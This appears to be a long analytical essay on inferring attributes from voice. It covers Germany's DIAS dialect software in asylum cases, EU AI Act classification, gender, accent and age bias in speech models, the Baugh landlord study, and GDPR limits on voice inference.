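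Recognition can fail for people whose speech differs from the recordings used to train the models. BAMF says it doesn't usually use DIAS on people with a lisp or a stutter, but this depends on an official noticing the impairment, perhaps in a language the official doesn't speak. Minority dialects should ideally be labelled "other dialect", but one that resembles Iraqi Arabic could easily be labelled Iraqi. BAMF says it only tests people who speak one of the dialects covered. But as Beck points out, officials use DIAS because they don't know where the person is from, so they can't reliably tell in advance whether it covers the person's dialect.

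Even perfect dialect recognition wouldn't tell an official where someone is from. According to guidance quoted by Manzotti, language analysis by humans reveals "the place (or one of the places)" where an applicant has socialised. A girl who leaves Syria for Egypt at eight and reaches Germany at eighteen may well sound Egyptian, and DIAS would be right to report that. The same goes for Afghans who grew up in Iran. Long stays in other countries are common among refugees, so the link between dialect and origin is probably weaker for them than for almost anyone else. Speakers of minority dialects may also be used to switching to a more widely understood variety with strangers, and may do so when DIAS records them over the phone.

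A dialect doesn't always identify a speaker's country, because dialects cross borders. Levantine Arabic is spoken across Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so identifying it correctly doesn't show whether someone is Syrian or Lebanese. People in parts of eastern Syria speak Arabic much like that of Iraq. An applicant from there could truthfully claim to be Syrian, have their dialect accurately classified as "Iraqi", and appear to have lied. An official who knows where the dialects are spoken can catch this, and BAMF is supposed to take their distribution into account, but a percentage on a report doesn't show that a dialect crosses a border.

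The main question in refugee law is an applicant's nationality, which may differ from the country where they grew up. Manzotti suggests it would be better to ask about the applicant's place of birth, their parents' nationality, past attempts to get documents, and access to rights reserved for citizens. Stateless people are a partial exception, because under EU law the relevant country is the one where they used to live, and dialect is more direct evidence of that than of nationality.

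The meaning of a mismatch therefore depends on the applicant's account. Maghrebi Arabic calls for an explanation from someone who claims to have spent their whole life in Damascus, but may not from someone who grew up in a border town or spent ten years in exile. DIAS would not flag a Lebanese applicant who falsely claims to be Syrian, because "Levantine" fits both countries. It is best at catching false claims that cross large dialect boundaries, and an interpreter may well notice those anyway.

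### How many contradictions are false

A hypothetical example shows how reliable a DIAS result is when it contradicts an applicant. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 900 tell the truth about their country and 100 don't. DIAS errs in 15% of cases. Assume that every error about a truthful applicant contradicts them, and that every error about an untruthful one fits their false story.

| | Result contradicts applicant | Result fits | Total |
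|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Untruthful | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 applicants whom DIAS contradicts, 135 (61%) are telling the truth. A contradiction is still evidence, because it raises the chance that an applicant is untruthful from 10% to 39%. That justifies asking further questions, but it is too weak to justify disbelieving the applicant.

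The share of contradictions that are false depends on the assumptions. If only half of the errors about truthful people contradicted the country they named, the share would be 44%. If instead half of the untruthful applicants named a country in their own dialect area, DIAS would contradict fewer of them, and the share would be 73%. The example also leaves out truthful people whose dialect is correctly recognised but misleading about their country of origin. Including them would raise the share.

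According to the government's 2023 answer, the DIAS report did not support the applicant's account in 22% of cases in 2022, the same proportion as in the example, and in 19% of cases in the first half of 2023. This match does not confirm the example, because the 2022 figure would be the same if nobody had lied and DIAS had been wrong 22% of the time. The government also warns that staff recorded these results by hand and that the data have limited reliability.

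### Does the result only support a human decision?

BAMF's main reply to its critics is that DIAS doesn't decide asylum cases. According to the government's November 2026 answer, the results can neither confirm nor refute what applicants say about their origin. They are a supplementary hint that doesn't bind officials, who decide based on the whole file. Applicants can respond to a contradictory result at the interview. If serious doubts about nationality remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases order a separate language report from outside linguists. According to the 2023 answer, nobody counts how often this happens.

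If officials treat the result this way, most of the errors in the example above mean a truthful applicant has to answer some extra questions. Critics argue that officials often won't. People tend to defer to a machine they regard as objective (automation bias), and Beck found that BAMF doesn't specifically train staff to resist this bias or teach them properly where DIAS goes wrong. The pressure to defer is also strong when an applicant has no papers, because the dialect result may be the only apparently reliable information in the file apart from the applicant's own account.

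Manzotti thinks the timing makes this worse, because DIAS runs before the interview and the official hears the applicant's story already knowing whether it conflicts with the software's result. Manzotti also sees a double standard. BAMF's instructions call for the test when applicants can't establish their nationality beyond doubt, yet the office accepts as its own evidence a tool that is wrong perhaps one time in five. In *AI and Asylum in the EU Legal Framework* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Agnese Palazzi worries that officials who have a percentage from the software may be less willing to give applicants the benefit of the doubt, which asylum law extends to people who can't document their claims.

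It is much less clear how often any of this changes a decision. AlgorithmWatch reports that DIAS has strongly influenced some people's cases, but individual cases can't show how common that is. A clearer test would be to compare decisions for otherwise similar applicants whose claims were supported or contradicted by DIAS. BAMF could not tell Beck precisely how officials weigh the result. This makes the result hard for applicants to challenge, and as of June 2026 Beck knew of no pending court case about DIAS. The critics have a plausible mechanism and a few troubling cases, and BAMF has a written policy, but none of this measures what officials do.

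### How the Commission's draft guidelines classify it

Under the EU AI Act, it makes no difference to the classification that a human takes the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, state this for all the listed uses. (A high-risk system is legal but has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.)

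Point 1(a) of the Act's high-risk list covers remote biometric identification, which means establishing who someone is without their active involvement. In the draft, the Commission excludes from this point a tool that analyses an asylum seeker's voice sample to find their country and region of origin. The applicant takes part knowingly, and the tool doesn't try to establish which person is speaking.

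That takes dialect software out of one category only, and the same entry refers readers to the sections on biometric categorisation and migration. In the migration section, under point 7(c), the Commission lists as high-risk a system that analyses recorded speech to indicate a likely country or region of origin, for use in deciding whether someone is eligible. The Commission doesn't name DIAS, but the description fits it closely. (Point 7(a), on lie detectors, is unlikely to apply, since recognising a dialect isn't an attempt to detect deception.)

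A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system does only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The draft makes it hard for BAMF to argue that a hint before an interview is preparation. A tool that only highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's statements can qualify for this exemption, but not if it recommends follow-up questions or assesses credibility. DIAS doesn't write the questions, but its report is meant to prompt them. The Commission also treats a system as high-risk if its output is used to challenge evidence, even at an early stage.

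It is less certain whether dialect software also counts as biometric categorisation. To count, it would have to infer a sensitive attribute, which here would be ethnic origin. A country isn't an ethnic group, although Manzotti notes that human analysts are sometimes asked to check whether an applicant belongs to a particular ethnic group. A system that checked this automatically from biometric data would probably fall into both categories, and an outside body would then have to assess it.

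High-risk status won't necessarily make DIAS much more visible to the people it affects. Providers normally register high-risk systems in a public EU database, but Palazzi points out that asylum and migration systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and national authorities can see.

### Plans beyond Germany

As of June 2026, Germany was the only country actively using software of this kind, though other countries had shown interest. BAMF proposed a joint pilot project in 2020, and the German interior ministry later confirmed to parliament that Austria, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Greece, Switzerland and Lithuania were taking part. Several of these countries already use human analysts to assess applicants' speech.

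In its 2023 digital strategy, the EU's asylum agency proposed a common European platform, to be developed over ten years. Software would make a first assessment, and a shared pool of human analysts would handle harder cases. The agency describes the German system as fast and reliable, and Manzotti expects the European tool to draw heavily on it.

Germany's plans for AI in asylum and immigration cases go well beyond dialect recognition. Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, report plans to use it in processing asylum decisions, visa applications and residence permits. In MiGAZIN's *KI in Asylverfahren* (2026), 37 organisations warn that training such systems on sensitive asylum files risks discrimination and errors that are hard to trace.

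A European tool might have more influence than DIAS does now. Under the EU's new asylum rules, authorities screen people at the border within seven days, before entry, and record an indication of their nationality. Applicants from countries whose citizens rarely receive protection then go into a border procedure with fewer safeguards. The screening rules don't mention language software, but Manzotti thinks their wording allows it. An applicant could have an objection noted on the form, but it would be unlikely to lead to further checks at that stage. BAMF can say that applicants whose stated origin DIAS contradicts get to explain at the interview, but in Manzotti's scenario, a wrong guess about someone's dialect could determine which procedure they enter before they have that interview.

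## Unequal errors and unequal treatment by voice

DIAS can harm applicants by getting their dialect wrong, but a system can also wrong people when its guess is right or when it shouldn't have guessed at all. If a voice assistant mishears Polish-accented callers more often than others and books the clinic's caller for the wrong day, that is a case of unequal errors. If it correctly infers that she is an older woman and gives her worse advice because of it, that is unequal treatment. If it serves a different caller well but calls them "ma'am" when they are not a woman, it has imposed a category they reject.

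Speech recognition is the best-known example of unequal errors. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) cites an audit of five commercial recognisers that made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. It also cites findings that Whisper transcribes speech in second-language accents markedly less accurately than American English. Transcribing everyone's words more accurately reduces this problem, as does better dialect recognition in a system like DIAS.

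Unequal treatment is different, because a system has to tell groups apart before it can treat them differently. Suppose a call router makes everyone it takes for a woman wait ten extra minutes, and it gets a caller's sex right with probability *a*. Women then wait 10*a* extra minutes on average and men wait 10(1 − *a*), a difference of

10(2*a* − 1) minutes.

If a router guesses callers' sex at random (*a* = 0.5), men and women wait equally long on average. At 75% accuracy women wait 5 minutes longer than men, and at 99% they wait 9.8 minutes longer. As accuracy improves, fewer men are mislabeled as women and made to wait, so the delay falls increasingly on women.

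Results from Holtermann and colleagues provide some evidence of this pattern in real models. Across seven models, those better at detecting gender also stereotyped more. Voxtral, which identified the speaker's gender correctly 53.5% of the time, showed no significant bias when choosing professions for speakers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was correct 99% of the time, the odds of choosing the male-typed profession were about 1.9 times as high for a man as for a woman. This is only a correlation, and the more biased models also tended to be larger.

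Accuracy is even less help to people who reject the categories, such as a non-binary caller whom a system can only label "male" or "female". Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models*, suggest that a model may need to consider the speaker's gender when asked "What are my sex chromosomes?" But a model can't determine someone's chromosomes from their voice, least of all a trans speaker's, and it can explain the usual patterns without guessing the speaker's gender. The paper also raises ethical concerns about assuming someone's gender identity from their voice.

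In a US survey of 1,000 people by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6% said they would avoid voice systems that infer attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape replies. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (42.8%) than among daily users (8.3%). The survey doesn't distinguish objections to being labeled from fears about what a system would do with the label.

### Calls to landlords

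People also discriminate by voice, and a classic experiment measured this over the phone. For *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999), John Baugh called landlords who had advertised apartments in five parts of the San Francisco area. Baugh, who is African American and grew up in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, speaks three dialects: African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (associated with Mexican Americans) and Standard American English. He called each landlord in all three, in random order and at least half an hour apart, giving a different name and return number each time. He opened every call with the same sentence about the advertised apartment.

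| Area | White residents | Appointments, Standard | Appointments, African American | Appointments, Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7% | 57.6% | 79.3% | 61.9% |
| Oakland | 32.5% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 58.3% |
| San Francisco | 53.6% | 71.9% | 63.5% | 53.2% |
| Palo Alto | 84.9% | 63.1% | 48.3% | 31.9% |
| Woodside | 94.7% | 70.1% | 28.7% | 21.8% |

When Baugh phoned landlords in three dialects to ask for an appointment, the standard dialect got him one more than twice as often as either of the others in Woodside, the whitest area. In East Palo Alto, African American English got him appointments most often. Landlords were probably reacting to the group they thought the caller belonged to, since a general dislike of non-standard speech wouldn't explain that reversal.

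Baugh made all the calls himself and knew the hypothesis, so he could have biased the results by exaggerating the dialects or sounding less friendly in some of them. To test for exaggeration, the researchers played recordings of Baugh and 20 other speakers to 421 Stanford students, who chose each speaker's ethnicity and gender from six combinations. The students identified his three voices as intended 84% to 91% of the time, similar to their accuracy for the other speakers.

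Fifty white students at the University of Delaware identified a speaker's dialect correctly 72% of the time from the word "hello" alone, which lasted about 0.4 seconds, compared with 33% expected by chance. They were right 88% of the time for Standard, 80% for Chicano and only 46% for African American English, which they often mistook for Standard. Purnell and colleagues point out that the Chicano voice was easier to recognise than the African American one and was also the least successful with landlords in four of the five areas. That fits the idea that better recognition allows more discrimination, although landlords may also have been more prejudiced against Latinos.

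Baugh isn't Latino, so any landlord who turned him away for sounding Latino was wrong about him. Unequal treatment can follow from a wrong inference as well as a correct one, and the law has to address both.

### Accent and perceived attributes in law

US law doesn't list accent as a protected attribute, so a claimant has to connect it to one that is, usually national origin or race. Purnell and colleagues describe two housing cases that came out differently. In *HUD v. Ross* (1994), the judge accepted that two women's accents had revealed their Hispanic origin to a landlord. In *HUD v. Cox* (1991), the judge couldn't identify any particular racial or ethnic background from a man's voice and doubted that anyone could have identified one over a poor intercom.

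The judge in *Cox* also held that intentional discrimination requires knowledge of the person's group. It is unclear what would count as knowledge in a model that never names a group but responds differently to its members. A disparate impact claim, which doesn't require intent, might suit such a case better, but it needs evidence of how the system affects whole groups.

Federal employment regulations treat the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group as part of national origin. Employers can still reject someone whose accent materially interferes with the job. A federal appeals court accepted this defence in *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a case about a Filipino applicant for a clerk's job dealing with the public. Disability law expressly protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled, but courts have disagreed about whether Title VII, the main employment discrimination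 statute, protects someone whom an employer mistakes for a member of another ethnic group.

EU law also deals with accent mainly through ethnic origin, and an accent alone may not be enough to establish that. But the victim doesn't have to belong to the ethnic group concerned. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, and the Court of Justice held that EU race equality law could protect a local shopkeeper who wasn't Roma. The same reasoning would give Baugh a good argument. A practice that appears neutral, such as a telephone test that accented speakers fail more often, counts as indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

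EU protection against discrimination also depends on the attribute. The directives ban ethnic discrimination in jobs, housing and services, but ban age discrimination only at work. If the clinic's assistant gave older callers worse advice, those callers would have to rely on national law.

These rights are hard to use if the caller doesn't know what happened. A landlord can claim the flat is taken. Someone talking to a voice assistant gets one reply and can't compare it with what another voice would have received, although researchers can make that comparison.

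### Changing only the voice

Researchers usually test for unequal treatment by giving a model the same words in different voices and comparing its replies. Many early tests were multiple-choice, and Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, checked whether the results predict how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave three models extra training to choose certain answers, such as the one that goes against a gender stereotype. On one benchmark, this training raised the share of female voices for which Qwen2-Audio chose that answer from 42.7% to 99.3%. On a second benchmark, the same training raised the share only from 23.3% to 25.0% for female voices, but from 26.7% to 53.3% for male voices.

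The effect was just as inconsistent on open tasks such as career advice and interview screening. Even after training against stereotypes, models sometimes suggested nursing to female voices and healthcare leadership roles to male ones. The open tasks used only 20 synthetic voices, and the nursing example is an informal observation, but the study gives good reason to distrust a passing score on a multiple-choice test.

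Conflicting results from other studies support the same conclusion. Holtermann and colleagues found clear gender bias in Qwen2-Audio and none in a LLaMA-Omni model. *VoiceBBQ* (2025) found almost no effect of gender or accent in Qwen2-Audio but significant effects in LLaMA-Omni.

Choi and colleagues come closest to finding no difference. They put 1,151 questions to six LLaMA-Omni models in eight synthetic voices, four male and four female. Answers to male and female voices overlapped almost completely, with most scores above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. But on questions with a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female answer, five of the six models significantly favoured the male one overall. A model can therefore give both sexes the same answers and still suit one better. The answers may also be similar because the models are poor at detecting gender from voice, since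 the LLaMA-Omni model that Holtermann and colleagues tested identified the speaker's gender correctly only 36% of the time.

Many voice systems make little use of sound even when they should. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested whether systems change their actions when the sound of a call requires it, such as when a caller whispers in fear. Only 11 of 23 systems did so measurably more than a pipeline that reads a transcript. The benchmark doesn't test speaker gender, but it suggests that some systems look unbiased because they mostly ignore the voice.

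*VIBE* gives stronger evidence of silent use, because it uses human recordings and lets models answer freely. For its gender test, 91 actors read the same 12 sentences. The score compares how often each answer appears for men and for women, from 0 for identical distributions to 100 for no overlap. Averaged over 12 models, it was 14.0 for hobby suggestions and 1.9 for reviews of job candidates. DeSTA, the most biased model, scored 45.9 on hobbies, more often suggesting cooking or yoga to women and hiking or martial arts to men. (*VIBE* describes a score of 46 as groups that barely overlap. By its own formula, though, the two distributions still share 54%.)

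The low score for job candidates is only partly reassuring. Seven of the 12 models showed no significant gender difference there, but most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay. If an employer wanted assessments that distinguished more between candidates, the models might also discriminate more by gender.

In the accent study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, human raters found replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents less helpful. The replies were about equally polite to everyone. An automated judge rated replies to Eastern European women least helpful on average, at 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for southern British women. Low-rated replies were about half as long as good ones and often generic. Two of the three models transcribed all the accents about equally well, so misheard words probably don't explain the whole gap. The clinic's Polish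 caller might get a polite answer that leaves out what she needs to know.

Voice models can also give different medical advice depending on how a patient sounds. In *MedVoiceBias*, Tam and Chen (2025) turned 170 patient cases into speech in 36 synthetic voices and asked six models whether each patient needed surgery. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the largest age gap, recommending surgery for 85.3% of cases in young voices and 73.5% in old ones. Three models also showed significant gender gaps. When Tam and Chen told the models to reason about the diagnosis first, the gender gaps disappeared, but five of the six models still had age gaps. The age gap reversed in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which then recommended surgery for 23.7% of cases in young voices and 28.2% in old ones.

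Unequal errors could produce this gap even without age discrimination. There were only six older voices, and a speech recogniser got 8.9% of their words wrong, against 6.1% for young voices. Small transcription mistakes can greatly change a model's advice. Without the reasoning step, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when it read the original text and in 14.8% when it read an automatic transcript, which makes it too unstable to advise patients of any age on surgery.

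Shamsaie and Modarressi offer a possible explanation of how a voice affects replies that never mention it. In a speech encoder's vectors, some directions mostly carry the meaning of the words and others mostly carry the voice. If the two sets of directions were at right angles, a component that read only the meaning would get the same result for every voice. In practice they overlap. The researchers measure the overlap as Λ, which runs from 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same directions). In their simplified model, the average squared gap between two groups in what such a component reads is

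δ²Λ / *m*,

where δ is the distance between the groups' average vectors and *m* is the number of directions in each set. Across ten encoders, the measured gaps rose closely with Λ (a correlation of 0.93). An add-on that pushed the two sets apart cut the overlap by 72% and roughly halved the gaps between groups, while keeping the information about the voice. So developers may be able to reduce silent use without making attributes unrecoverable, although these gaps were in the encoders' vectors and not in an assistant's replies.

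### OpenAI's test of 27 voices

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a more reassuring result. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that it would behave the same for all of them. To test this, the company generated spoken prompts using 27 voice samples from English speakers from many countries, and compared the results with those for three of its standard voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did marginally but not significantly worse with the varied voices. Its refusals of unsafe requests didn't appear to vary by voice.

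This is useful evidence about unequal errors but provides little evidence about unequal treatment. The tests checked whether answers were correct and whether the model refused when it should, so they couldn't have detected the difference in promotion advice that He and colleagues later found. An average over 27 voices can also hide poor performance for one of them. If accuracy fell by 20 percentage points for one voice and stayed the same for the rest, the average would fall by 0.7 points.

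The training may still have helped. In tests by Holtermann and colleagues, the speaker's gender only slightly affected GPT-4o's choice of profession, with an odds ratio of about 1.1. Typed first names had a larger effect, with an odds ratio of about 1.5. The other three models in that comparison showed more bias with voices than with names.

Most of these experiments, including OpenAI's, use synthetic speech because it keeps the words identical, but this speech is less realistic. OpenAI acknowledges that its test speech may not capture the intonation, background noise and overlapping talk of real use. A speech generator may also produce a stereotyped accent.

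Processing can also create differences that listeners don't notice. Holtermann and colleagues found that their pitch-shifting software changed models' answers even when the shift was negligible. For the lowest-pitched voices, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose female-typed adjectives 25.2% of the time with the original recordings and 34.2% in the processed baseline. That 9-point increase is larger than the 7.9-point difference between its answers to the lowest and highest voices. The researchers corrected for this by processing both sets of voices, but anyone comparing processed with unprocessed speech could easily mistake such an artefact for bias.

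### Auditing without guessing who people are

All of this research depends on knowing which group each voice belongs to. The audit that found almost twice as many recognition errors for Black speakers, for example, would have been impossible without information about race. The main objection to a blanket ban on inferring protected attributes is that it could hide the discrimination it is meant to prevent, because nobody can tell whether a system serves groups equally without group labels.

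One reply is that volunteers can report their own attributes. This respects how people see themselves and covers attributes that nobody can reliably hear. But volunteers may not resemble a system's users, and may not include people from small groups. Self-reports can also differ from what a system responds to. When Tam and Chen compared 200 Common Voice profiles with how the speakers sounded, the stated age didn't match in 18% of cases and the stated gender in 5%.

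When people's voices don't match their self-reports, an audit based on those self-reports understates unequal treatment. Suppose a system treats people differently depending on whether they sound male or female, and 5% of both men and women sound like the other sex. By the router formula, the audit would find 90% of the gap (2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9), which is tolerable for gender. An audit of treatment by apparent age should probably record how old people sound as well as how old they are.

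A stronger reply is to label only test recordings. None of the experiments above had to infer a real user's attributes, and even the EU AI Act's ban does not rule out labelling datasets. Shamsaie and Modarressi show that this approach can work even with a closed commercial model. They generated 120 sentences in 24 voices and ten speaking styles, then gave the model pairs of clips that differed in only one respect. To judge whether a gap between groups could be due to chance, they repeatedly reassigned whole voices to groups at random and checked how often a gap that large appeared. In simulations, the method detected a true gap of nine percentage points and raised a false alarm 5.8% of the time.

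But a test set covers only the groups someone thought to include. This one has two genders and four accents, none of them African American English. It also can't show, for example, that a system fails older callers on bad phone lines unless someone has recorded or simulated those calls.

Aggregate statistics from real use, such as complaint rates by region, could fill that gap without labelling anyone. But an average can hide poor results for a small group. If 95 of every 100 people calling Woodside landlords spoke Standard English and five spoke African American English, Baugh's figures imply that 68% of callers would get an appointment. That is only slightly below the 70% for Standard English alone, even though the speakers of African American English would be less than half as likely as the others to get one.

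A company could instead have software guess each caller's group, add the call's result to that group's running total and delete the guess. Of the options for auditing, a blanket ban on inference would rule out only this one. But if the groups are equally large and the classifier is 60% accurate for both, with random errors, the audit will find only a fifth of any gap between them. It may find even less if the errors aren't random. For example, a classifier might recognise mild Polish accents but label callers with strong ones "native speaker", and the assistant misunderstands those callers most.

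The need for audits is therefore a good reason to allow labelled test data, but a much weaker reason to guess the attributes of everyone who calls. To find problems that appear only in real calls, the clinic could invite a sample of callers to state their age, sex and first language, then check whether their appointments were booked correctly.

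## Privacy: learning what a speaker did not say

A caller who answers the clinic's survey decides whether to reveal her age and first language. If software works them out from her voice, she doesn't get that choice. The privacy argument against voice inference starts from this difference:

1. People can't speak without giving off cues to attributes such as sex, age and origin.
2. By speaking, they haven't chosen to disclose those attributes.
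3. A system can record what it infers about huge numbers of people and combine it with other information.
4. So inferring an attribute needs a justification of its own, beyond the reason for processing the words.

The first premise is hard to deny. People can disguise their voices for a sentence or two, but not all day, and they rarely know which cues a system uses. The second is a bit weaker than it looks, because some people use their voices to tell others who they are. Someone may keep a regional accent out of pride, and a trans woman may train her voice so that strangers hear a woman. But they are telling the people they talk to, which isn't the same as agreeing to have that information recorded in a database.

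The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that recording undisclosed facts about people requires a reason. Most people would probably accept this, and data protection law is based on it. The argument shows only that whoever infers facts from a voice must justify doing so, not that the inference is wrong. The clinic has a good reason to process the caller's words, since she wants to move her appointment, but that doesn't give it a reason to infer her ethnic origin.

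### What a receptionist hears

The best objection to the privacy argument is that any human listener hears the same things. A receptionist would also notice that a caller is an older woman with a Polish accent, and nobody thinks this invades her privacy. Listeners can't help forming such impressions, so if the inference itself were an invasion of privacy, every phone call would involve one.

Critics usually reply that hearing is harmless but that what can happen afterwards is not. A clinic receptionist who takes 80 calls a day forgets most of the voices by evening. A company answering calls for 500 such clinics could label 40,000 callers a day, keep every label, and let staff search for everyone who sounded Polish and over sixty. It could pass the list to an advertiser who never heard the calls. It could also run next year's classifier on this year's recordings, so callers can't know what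 the company might later infer from their voices.

This reply is much weaker against a system that uses a vocal cue for a moment and keeps nothing. Such a system may still treat people unfairly, but that is mainly a discrimination problem. The reply also applies to humans who keep records, since a receptionist who types "sounds foreign" into a file creates the same kind of label as the software.

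EU law gives little support to the idea that audible information is free to use. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". In its 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this exception applies only if the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The case was about website visits and "Like" buttons, but someone who phones a clinic hasn't acted to make the information in their voice public either.

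### Askers, bystanders and mistakes

Suppose an English learner asks a voice assistant how strong her Polish accent is. The second premise fails here because she chose to raise the subject. Her request is reason enough to answer, but not to store "Polish accent" in her profile or use it for advertising. The assistant also can't be sure that the voice belongs to the person asking. Someone could play a recording of a colleague and ask whether he sounds gay. To rule that out, the assistant would have to check who is speaking, which raises its own privacy problems.

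The argument is stronger for a bystander. If the clinic caller's husband says something in the background, he hasn't chosen to talk to the system and may not know it is listening. His wife can't consent for him. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court held that the protection of sensitive data covers information about any person, whether or not they use the service. The exception for published data applies only to what people have made public about themselves.

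Wrong inferences also raise privacy concerns, so the weak accuracy figures for attributes such as income and sexual orientation are not much comfort. If the system marks the caller as a smoker because she has a cold, she has arguably lost no privacy, since it has revealed nothing true about her, but the false record spreads as easily as a true one. The GDPR gives her a right to have inaccurate data corrected, provided that she finds out about it. Asking for deletion would be better, because to correct the label she would have to tell the clinic whether she smokes, which she hadn't chosen to disclose.

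### When voice data gets special protection in the EU

Under the GDPR, a recording of an identifiable caller is personal data, but it isn't automatically special category data. Voice data can qualify if it is used for biometric identification, as when a bank compares a customer's voice with a stored template to check who is calling. It can also qualify because of what it reveals, even if no one uses the voice to identify the person.

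Two judgments show how far this second route reaches. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and published most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Readers could often deduce the official's sexual orientation from that name, although a name isn't sensitive in itself. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether such deductions count as sensitive data.

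The GDPR restricts data "revealing" ethnic origin or beliefs and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could imply a more direct link. The Court rejected this distinction because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that reveal someone's health status, and because a narrow reading would have undermined the protection. Data that can indirectly disclose sexual orientation therefore belong to the special categories. By the same reasoning, voice data from which a clinic deduces an illness would belong there too.

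In *Meta Platforms*, Meta had collected data about people's visits to other websites and apps and linked it to their Facebook accounts. The Court went further, holding that this is special-category processing if it can reveal sensitive information, even if the user never typed anything in.

Neither case involved voices, and it isn't clear how they apply to a plain recording. On a broad reading, any recording of an accent could reveal ethnic origin, so even using an answering machine would have to meet the strict conditions. Under another part of *Meta Platforms*, if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the restrictions apply to the whole set. This makes the broad reading harder to dismiss, because words and accent are very hard to separate.

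But the Court also left the German court to decide whether Meta's data "actually allow" sensitive information to be revealed, which suggests that the strength of the deduction matters. A partner's name is usually much better evidence of someone's sexual orientation than an accent is of their ethnic origin. The clearest case is a system that makes the deduction itself and stores a label such as "ethnic Polish". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has clarified that inferences about sensitive characteristics may themselves be special-category data.

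Even for a label outside the special categories, such as "female, 60+", the clinic would need a legal ground. Under *Meta Platforms*, it could claim that it needs the label to perform its contract with the caller only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the service. The Court doubted that even personalised content met this test for a social network, and the clinic can move an appointment without guessing the caller's sex.

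The clinic could instead claim a legitimate interest. It would have to tell callers what the interest is and show that nothing less intrusive would work as well. Showing that is probably the hardest part, because the clinic can usually ask the caller or look in its own records. It would also have to show that callers' rights don't outweigh the interest, and processing that callers don't reasonably expect counts against the clinic.

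### What explicit consent would require

Explicit consent is the most obvious way to make inferences about special-category attributes lawful. The most relevant official guidance is European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants* (2021), which the Board finalised that July. Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants* summarises how they divide an assistant's work into four purposes. Carrying out a command can rest on the contract with the user. Using recordings to improve the system requires consent, and recognising users by voice requires explicit consent. Profiling people to personalise content can rest on the contract if it is an intrinsic part of the service that users expect, but profiling for advertising needs consent. (The Court's later judgment makes the contract option for personalisation look doubtful.)

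The guidelines' rules on explicit consent concern identification, but consent to an inference about health or ethnic origin would also have to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous. The law firm Pearl Cohen (2021) reports that, under the draft guidelines, consent to a voiceprint counts as free only if users can get equivalent functions without one. The draft also called for keeping voiceprints on the user's device.

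The clinic would therefore have to tell callers before any analysis which attributes the system will infer and why, ask for separate consent, and book appointments just as well for those who refuse. A general notice that the clinic records calls for quality purposes wouldn't be enough. If the clinic were the only one in the area, it would also have a harder time showing that callers had a real choice. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court treated a company's dominant position as an important but not decisive factor in whether people consent freely.

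Consent doesn't solve the bystander problem, since a guest can speak before anyone asks them for it. An assistant could try to ignore everyone except its consenting owner, but telling them apart by voice would require it to analyse the guest's voice first.

A simpler solution is to avoid giving the system the voice. Under the principle of least privilege, a long-standing security rule, each part of a system gets only the access it needs for its job. Applying this rule, He and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether a task requires direct audio before using it. A language model that reschedules appointments can usually work from a transcript. An emergency line might have a better case for letting the model hear that a caller is whispering.

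### Spotify's patent

A music service has a much weaker case. In April 2021 the digital rights group Access Now (2021) wrote to Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, about a speech-recognition patent the company had recently obtained. The letter quotes Spotify's claim that the technology can detect "emotional state, gender, age, or accent" and use this information to recommend music. Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology.

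Access Now's *Dear Spotify* (2021) makes four objections to Spotify analysing users' voices. Spotify could use people's moods to manipulate them. Inferring gender would discriminate against trans and non-binary people. An always-on device would constantly take in sensitive information, and the stored data would attract hackers and government agencies. The group also objected to Spotify trying to work out how many people are in the room, which would extend the analysis to bystanders.

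Access Now overstates the objection about gender when it says it is impossible to infer gender without discriminating. A system can mislabel someone and still recommend the same songs it would have otherwise. The objection to constant listening is more convincing. Spotify can learn what people like from what they play, and it can ask for their age, so it would struggle to show that it needs to infer any of this from household conversation.

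Spotify replied on 15 April that it had "never implemented the technology described in the patent" in its products and had "no plans to do so". This answer is meaningful because a patent shows only that a company wanted to protect an idea. But it didn't stop Spotify from using the technology later or licensing it to others. In May a coalition including more than 180 musicians and human rights organisations asked for a public promise never to use, license, sell or monetise it. Access Now says Spotify missed the coalition's deadline of 18 May. In November the group turned to Spotify's largest investors.

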